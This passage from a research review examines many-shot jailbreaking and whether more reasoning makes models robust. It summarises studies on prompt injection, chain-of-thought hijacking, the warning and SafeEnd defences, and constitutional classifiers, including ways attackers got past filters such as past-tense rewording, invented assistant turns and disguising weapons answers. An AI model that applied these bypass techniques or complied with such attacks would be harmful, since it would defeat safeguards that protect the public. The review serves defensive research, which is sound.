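In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried the many-shot attack on the two o1 models, mostly with mathematics. They told the model in each prompt to ignore everything between two markers and then solve a problem. The attacker controlled the text between the markers and filled it with problems whose solutions were all wrong in the same way, each with a remark insisting that the user wanted the wrong answer. The problem the model had to solve was an addition, a multiplication or a harder question from MATH, a public collection. The attacker wanted the model to answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

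Longer attacks worked better in all nine combinations. But for an attack of any given length in tokens, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI's researchers only let the models reason more, without training them to resist the attack.

Attack success didn't always fall steadily as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often with a little more, and then succeeded less often as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needs some computation to do what the attacker wants, since it has to solve the problem before it can multiply the result.

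One published chain of reasoning comes from a prompt with 22 examples. In it, the model writes that all the examples end in 42 and raises 42 as a possible answer. It then writes that the examples are inside the block it was told to ignore, and multiplies 66 by 53 correctly.

These success rates don't reveal whether reasoning lowers the exponent of the power law or only raises its intercept. With an ordinary model, researchers can read off the probability of a prepared answer directly. A reasoning model might write any of a vast number of chains $r$ before its answer $a$ to a prompt $p$, so the probability is a sum over all of them:

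$$P(a \mid p) = \sum_r P(r \mid p)\,P(a \mid p, r)$$

The sum has too many terms to add up, so researchers have to estimate it by sampling. Like success rates, sampling works badly for rare answers.

### Harmful requests and unclear rules

More reasoning made no clear difference when Zaremba and colleagues used many-shot prompts with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time at every level of reasoning they tested. That is far below Claude 2.0's rates, but longer reasoning can't be the main cause, because the success rate was already low at the lowest level. That low starting rate also left little room for improvement. When the researchers reworded the requests in the past tense, the success rate reached 25%, and additional reasoning didn't seem to reduce it.

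Zaremba and colleagues explain this by how clear the rule is in each of the two kinds of task. A sum has one correct answer that anyone can check. Whether an answer about wrongdoing is harmful can depend on its detail and purpose, and human reviewers often disagree. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but gains little from it if the law is vague. They print an answer about how people plagiarised academic work in the past, which the automated grader counted as a failure although it contains little more than general descriptions of copying and paraphrasing.

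This is plausible, but the researchers decided the reworded requests were ambiguous only after looking at the answers, and they don't report how many of the apparent failures were debatable. Their explanation would be more convincing if people had sorted the requests into clear and unclear cases before the test.

Two of their other experiments suggest that more reasoning can help models resist harmful requests. One combined 60 requests that break OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst tenth of its answers. Scores improved almost steadily as reasoning increased. In the other, 40 people tried to jailbreak o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the averages at the three levels in between were nearly the same. Attacks that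 had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

### What the arithmetic test leaves out

The arithmetic test is closer to prompt injection than to the original many-shot attack. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads for someone else. The test's prompt labels the attacker's text as untrustworthy and includes an instruction to ignore it. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains no such instruction, so the model has to rely on its safety training to disregard the examples.

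Reasoning also makes a model better at arithmetic, so it makes the right answer more likely even without an attack. It does not make refusing a dangerous request more likely in the same way, and it could make a harmful answer more useful. The test is good evidence that a reasoning model can resist a long run of examples when clearly instructed to, but weak evidence that it will refuse a harmful request after hundreds of compliant dialogues.

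An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues combined 64 examples with a prompt that discourages the model from thinking, which made the attack much stronger on o1-mini but had less effect on o1-preview. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The researchers think the model was stuck in unproductive loops in those cases.

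### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the general test on 12 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, but without many-shot prompts. They set a budget of between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached the budget, they made it answer immediately, and if it stopped early, they added "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

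With the largest reasoning budget, QwQ-32B ignored injected instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35% with the smallest. It also protected a secret contained in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. More reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests; Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to explicit instructions in the prompt, which told the models what to ignore or protect. The harmful requests came with no equally precise rule, so these results agree with OpenAI's.

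The trend reversed when they checked the reasoning instead of the final answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of injection tests with nothing malicious in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. On harmful requests, the comparable share fell by 20 to 40% across the models. To explain this, Wu and colleagues suppose that each token has at least some small chance $q$ of being malicious, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one in $L$ tokens is then at least

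$$1 - (1-q)^L$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The assumption is strong because once a refusal is firmly established, the model may have almost no chance of writing anything harmful.

The final answers didn't become less safe, so the reversal matters only if an attacker can use the reasoning. Wu and colleagues accept that attackers often can't do so in prompt injection, where they want to change the model's output. The reversal is a serious problem for harmful requests, since the reasoning could contain the forbidden instructions even when the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the reasoning helps, but in a public competition people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1 models at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

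### Whether the model must already be robust

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. They started from a weak result in the OpenAI study. On images with small pixel changes designed to mislead a model, extra reasoning lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues argue that a model can't apply a safety instruction to an input it can't interpret properly, however long it reasons. Training on similar attacks should help the model interpret the input, which would make extra reasoning useful.

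They compared image-reading models with different amounts of such training. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on 200 altered images by 6.5 percentage points in the untrained model, 9.5 in a lightly trained one and 11 in a heavily trained one. The order fits the hypothesis, but the differences are small for 200 images. A stronger attack separated the models more clearly. Adding a defensive instruction, repeated five times, raised the number of steps the attacker needed from about 25 to 63 on the heavily trained model, but only from 6 to 7 on the untrained one. But in that test the extra computation came from a longer prompt, not from reasoning.

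McDonald and colleagues tested only images, so it is unclear how much of this applies to many-shot jailbreaking. The invented dialogues are ordinary text that a model can read easily, so the obstacle in the image tests is mostly absent. The hypothesis does suggest that reasoning would add more protection to a model already trained on many-shot attacks, such as Ackerman and Panickssery's.

### When reasoning makes models less safe

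Several studies of harmful requests found that reasoning made open models easier to jailbreak. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), turning on the thinking mode of three Qwen3 models raised the rate of harmful answers, from 30.9% to 41.5% in the largest. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports the same pattern in almost all its comparisons across nine models. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 were safest with reasoning switched off. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when they replaced its reasoning with a placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

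More reasoning doesn't consistently weaken attacks on OpenAI's newer models either. An automated attack in *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) succeeded against GPT-5 on 14% of *HarmBench* requests at minimal reasoning effort, 23% at low and none at medium. For OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that attacks aimed at the reasoning itself worked about equally well at low, medium and high effort.

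*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggests that studies disagree because some use attacks designed for reasoning models and others use general ones. That can't explain the Qwen3 result, which came from a general collection of jailbreak prompts. Differences in training may matter more. Zaremba and colleagues print an example of o1's reasoning that begins by recalling OpenAI's policies, so at least in that case the model used its reasoning to check a request against rules. A model that has learned to reason only about mathematics and code might instead use its reasoning to work out how to help with the request.

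*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made gpt-oss-20b refuse more often and the other three comply more often. None improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request, reasoning didn't change what the model usually did.

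Ri and colleagues also found that they could often predict whether a model would refuse a request before it produced any visible reasoning. They gave a simple classifier the model's internal activations at the first reasoning token. Comparing a request the model would refuse with one it would answer, the classifier ranked the first as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. If many-shot examples have already shifted these early activations towards compliance, as Chen and colleagues' measurements on ordinary models suggest, the reasoning that follows may do little to reverse the shift. But Ri and colleagues didn't test many-shot prompts.

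### Reasoning in long prompts

Fu and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that reasoning helps in long prompts. Besides explicit requests, they tested harmful goals that a model could recognise only by combining information from different parts of the text. These are the percentages of safe responses from gpt-oss-120b.

| Added text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
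| None | 72 | 91 | 92 |
| 64,000 tokens | 12 | 40 | 63 |

High reasoning effort raised the share of safe responses by 20 percentage points without the extra text and by 51 with it, yet more than a third of responses to the long prompts were still unsafe. The improvement likely came from better recognition of harmful goals. In prompts of 16,000 tokens, the smaller gpt-oss-20b failed to recognise the harmful goal in 73% of responses at low effort and 13% at high effort.

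A many-shot jailbreaking prompt states the harmful request openly, so reasoning about what the user wants helps a model less. The model might still benefit from noticing that the earlier dialogues are an attempt to influence it, but Fu and colleagues' test doesn't measure this.

A long prompt can also reduce the amount of reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, placed passages from Shakespeare before science questions. The average reasoning of gpt-oss-120b shrank from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 58%. A single earlier exchange about an unrelated problem shortened Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning on the same questions by 74%, although its accuracy barely changed. The models cut back most on checking their work after reaching a first answer. In the o1 example with 22 wrong answers, that kind of checking kept the model from answering 42.

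Zaremba and colleagues found that most of their attacks didn't noticeably shorten the model's reasoning, so shortening may not happen with every model or prompt. Rodionov and colleagues used only harmless problems, and neither study measured reasoning length on prompts containing hundreds of harmful dialogues. If those prompts do shorten reasoning, raising the effort setting would protect less than tests with short prompts suggest. The company running the model could at least detect the change, because a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning, as Zaremba and colleagues point out.

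## Warnings, filters and the record of deployed systems

A company that runs a model as a service can also defend it without changing the model, by adding text to each prompt or checking answers before users see them. Some of these measures have worked much better than the training Anil and colleagues tried. On Claude 2.0, a short written warning cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%.

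### Adding refusals or a warning

Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of added text. The first, placed before the attack, was a set of 20 harmful questions, each followed by Claude 2.0's refusal. It reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%. The second was a warning in two parts. A paragraph before the attack told the model that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that it was free to refuse. A sentence after the final request reminded the model to reply only if this didn't conflict with its principles. With the warning, the success rate was 2%, and it stayed low in shorter attacks, down to 8 examples.

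The test used only 256 questions, so the seven-point drop with the refusals could be due to chance, although success was slightly lower with them at every length. The drop with the warning is far too large to be chance. The paper's main text says the questions were deceptive requests, while its appendix says they came from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because in the main experiment prompts with 205 examples succeeded on 73% of deceptive requests and on an average of 59% across the categories, which is much closer to the 61% in this test.

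In Anthropic's announcement, Anil and colleagues say that a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt" produced the fall to 2%. The paper's experiment involved only modification, because every prompt got the warning. A deployed system might use a classifier to pick out suspicious prompts and add the warning only to those. That would spare ordinary users the warning, but it would protect only against attacks the classifier recognised, and the 2% figure doesn't measure how many it would miss.

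The researchers didn't test whether the warning makes the model less useful, and Anthropic said in its announcement that it was still studying this. A model given a warning before every question might refuse to answer a nurse who asks about overdoses. The researchers also measured only success rates, so their results don't show whether the warning flattened the power law or just delayed the rise beyond 205 examples.

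### SafeEnd

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a defence called SafeEnd, which adds a single fixed refusal after the user's request. In it, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant says it can't help. These are the many-shot success rates on *HarmBench*, in per cent, with no defence, with ten refusals inserted into the prompt, and with SafeEnd.

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals | SafeEnd |
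|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 34.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The middle column is consistent with the result on Claude 2.0, where inserted refusals also had little effect. Chen and colleagues label all these figures as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere they give Qwen's rate at that length as 22.0% and say it reached 39.5% only at 256 examples. The undefended rates for the two open models may therefore be their worst results at any length.

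SafeEnd didn't weaken as the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples. Without a defence, two further models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, complied with 10.7% and 12.1% of requests after 256 examples, and SafeEnd reduced both rates to 2.5% or less. Its side effects were small. On Llama, the added text took about 0.05 seconds to process in a test with 64 examples, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. Unnecessary refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test. The largest increase in such refusals was on Qwen, from 1.6% to 3.2% on a different test.

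Chen and colleagues also tried two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-teaming, in which the attacker reacts to the model's replies. SafeEnd reduced their success to 0.0% on all four models, even where the undefended rate was 100%. However, nobody had redesigned these attacks to get around SafeEnd, and they leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work. This gap is important because SafeEnd uses one fixed, published example.

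The attack prompts were also short and uniform. The average input to GPT-4o was 2,649 tokens, compared with nearly 70,000 in the longest attacks on Claude 2.0. Every harmful question in the invented dialogues began with "How can I", as does the question in SafeEnd's example. The example therefore looked like another of the attacker's dialogues, except that it ended in a refusal, and this similarity may have made it more effective. The results on Crescendo suggest that a matching format isn't essential, but a many-shot attack written in another style would test this better.

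With SafeEnd, the model still answered maths problems almost as accurately as before, which suggests that the result of exactly zero didn't come from the model losing track of the request. SafeEnd ends the prompt with an exchange about security checks, and if the model had simply continued that exchange, its answers to harmless questions would have suffered too.

### Why one refusal can offset many examples

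The averaging account can't easily explain these results. If a model gives every example equal weight, one refusal after 32 harmful dialogues makes up 3% of the average, and 20 refusals before 205 dialogues make up 9%. The 20 refusals should therefore have helped more than the single one, but they barely helped.

The Bayesian account explains how a single refusal can be so powerful. Suppose that a speaker who complies with nearly everything would refuse one harmful request in a thousand, while a cautious speaker would refuse almost every time. One refusal then divides the odds of the compliant speaker by about 1,000. If each harmful example multiplies those odds by 1.2, the refusal cancels

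$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln 1.2} \approx 38$$

examples. By the same calculation, however, 20 refusals should cancel about 760 examples, and on Claude 2.0 they failed against 205.

A learner that allows for behaviour to change partway through the prompt could produce both results. Twenty refusals followed by 205 compliant answers would look like an assistant that has stopped refusing, while 32 compliant answers followed by a refusal would look like one that has just started. This would also explain why Chen and colleagues found that the same refusal had little effect at the start of the prompt and much more at the end.

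Chen and colleagues use their account of fine-tuning to explain SafeEnd. They argue that safety training gathers refusals into a small region of the model's internal activations, so one refusal produces a strong push that outweighs many weak ones. They don't report measuring these pushes. Their formula also adds the refusal's effect to the activations of the harmful request, which can't be right for Llama or Qwen. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a refusal placed after the request can't change the request's activations. The refusal must act later, when the model attends to the whole prompt to generate its reply.

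The warning may also owe much of its success to its closeness to the reply, since half of it came after the final request. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in attacks, where an instruction to ignore safety rules often lost its effect as filler separated it from the request. Testing the two halves of the warning separately would show whether its position matters more than its wording. If position matters more, a defender doesn't have to match the attacker's number of examples, because the defender can always add text last.

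### Filters that read only the answer

A developer can also stop a jailbroken model's answer from reaching the user by using a classifier, a separate model that estimates whether a text is harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model without safety training generate questions and answers of each kind. They translated and paraphrased these, wrapped some in known jailbreaks, and fine-tuned classifiers on the results. The training data also included long attacks written by a language model.

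The system has an input filter that checks the prompt and an output filter that checks only the answer. The output filter updates its estimate of harm at every token and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. It doesn't receive the invented dialogues, so they can't affect how it classifies a given answer. Dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whether 5 examples or 500 came before them.

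Let $p(n)$ be the chance that the model writes a harmful answer after $n$ examples, and $d$ the share of harmful answers that the filter catches. The attack succeeds with probability

$$s(n) = p(n)(1-d)$$

If $d$ is 95%, the success rate can't exceed 5% however many examples the attacker adds. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log s(n) = -\log p(n) - \log(1-d)$$

The last term is a constant, about 3.0 in this case. It acts like a higher floor $K$, one of the two changes that Anil and colleagues said a lasting defence needs. None of their training experiments noticeably raised the floor, but a filter can raise it from outside the model.

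The calculation assumes that $d$ doesn't depend on $n$, but examples also influence the style of an answer, so a long prompt could make harmful answers harder for the filter to recognise. A 5% chance per attempt is still useful to an attacker who can try again, unless the company notices the repeated attempts.

### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

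Sharma and colleagues point out that none of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking, although participants did try prompts with a few examples. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, by rewording questions until they looked harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to earn points. Once they had found an easier way to win the money, they had little reason to spend hours on prompts with hundreds of examples.

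An automated test used a later version of the filters, trained to block information about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues built the attacks from published techniques, including those in the many-shot paper, and from new ones. Of 5,681 attempts that used techniques left out of the filters' training, 86% succeeded without the filters and less than 5% with them. These rates combine results from different techniques, so they don't show how well the filters handled long runs of examples.

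On prompts from the red-teaming, the input filter reduced the attack success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output filter brought it down to 0.5%. There is a stronger case for expecting the output filter to resist many-shot attacks, but in practice the system also relied heavily on the input filter, which reads the prompt.

### Filters that also read the prompt

Anthropic's next system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), used an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. The researchers built it because they found that attackers could get past a filter that sees only the output by having the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings.

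A filter that is itself a language model also has to read the invented dialogues. It may not react to them as a chatbot does, because it is trained to label text, and hundreds of harmful dialogues should themselves look suspicious. But it could still perform worse on very long prompts, as other models do, so its resistance to many-shot attacks needs to be tested directly.

The final version adds another possible weakness. To save computation, it first applies a linear probe, a simple formula that detects signs of harm in the chatbot's activations. Only exchanges that the probe flags go to a separate classifier. Chen and colleagues found that harmful examples make the activations for a harmful request look more like those for a harmless one. If the same shift misled the probe, the exchange would never reach the classifier. But the probe also checks activations while the chatbot writes its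 answer, and these may show signs of harm even if the activations for the request no longer do.

The published results don't settle this. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, they cut the conversations to 20,000 tokens, less than a third the length of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0. Their main red-teaming results combine all kinds of attack.

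### The cost in refusals and computation

The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's chat site, far too much for a real product. The later version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. In this table, computation is relative to the older design with separate input and output filters. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

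| Design | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the fall in computation. The newest design adds about 1% to the computation needed to run a model, if the older one added roughly a quarter, as the 2025 version did. The paper also compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but those figures come from systems with different rules. The older design's rate was 0.073% when measured alongside the new system, so the real improvement in refusals was much smaller.

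The evidence for better security is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the newest design in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found three or four, but that difference could be due to chance. Experts working outside the reward programme also found methods that defeated the third design on all the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

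These filters screen for weapons information, so they wouldn't stop a model from insulting people or writing most kinds of deceptive text. Broader filters interrupt more legitimate work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback and so perform like Mythos 5, which means the safeguards are triggered in fewer than 5%. The article calls the cybersecurity and biology filters "quite sensitive" and says they can frustrate users.

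### Limits on access

The most reliable defence is a short context window, which Anil and colleagues reject because it would lose the benefits of long inputs. A company could instead refuse assistant turns that its own model didn't write. Consumer chat sites already worked this way in 2024, but developers have good reasons to submit their own conversation history, such as showing the model the format they want or continuing a conversation started on another system.

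It is unclear whether any major developer blocks invented assistant turns. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four companies' models with a July 2026 jailbreak toolkit whose techniques include such turns. Blocking them might not be enough, because an attacker could still put the whole dialogue in one user message with made-up tags.

Limits can also depend on the user. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of risky requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk. This could make repeated many-shot attempts harder, but only after the account has been flagged.

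Like tag stripping, warnings, filters and access limits can't protect a model that people run themselves.

### Commercial models in late 2026

No many-shot curve for a commercial model of late 2026 appears to be public. Recent tests show large differences between companies' models, but those tests cover other attacks or much shorter prompts.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, made the widest comparison. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, one of which inserts a few invented turns in which the assistant complies. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, which covered weapons and cyberattacks.

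| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. All four were their companies' flagship models, so the gap is probably due more to safeguards than to size. The zeros are good evidence that a handful of invented turns, even combined with other tricks, no longer works well against the best-protected products. But a handful of turns had no effect on Claude 2.0 either. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

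These results describe models together with their safeguards, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in production. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that other models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Another lets an attacker adjust its approach over several turns and measures how often the model withstands all of a given number of attempts. This second test shows how the model's resistance changes with the number of attempts, but not with the number of examples in one prompt.

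OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", but gives no figures for this. A long trajectory could be a conversation or a software agent's session that includes the model's own refusals, so resistance there does not show how well Astra resists a many-shot prompt.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model and the product built on it can differ. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for Astra. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol in any area, including cyberattacks. The tests used different prompts, and OpenAI says it designed its prompts to defeat earlier models, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a likely explanation is that Sol's external safeguards stopped attacks that would have worked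 on the model alone.

Anthropic's models offer a cleaner way to separate the two. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable and Mythos are the same model, except that Fable has additional classifiers. Giving both the same many-shot prompts, from ten examples to several thousand, would show how much protection the classifiers add at each length. If Mythos complied steadily more often as the prompts grew longer, while the attack's success rate against Fable stayed flat, the weakness that Anil and colleagues found would still be in the model, and the classifiers would be blocking the attacks that exploit it.
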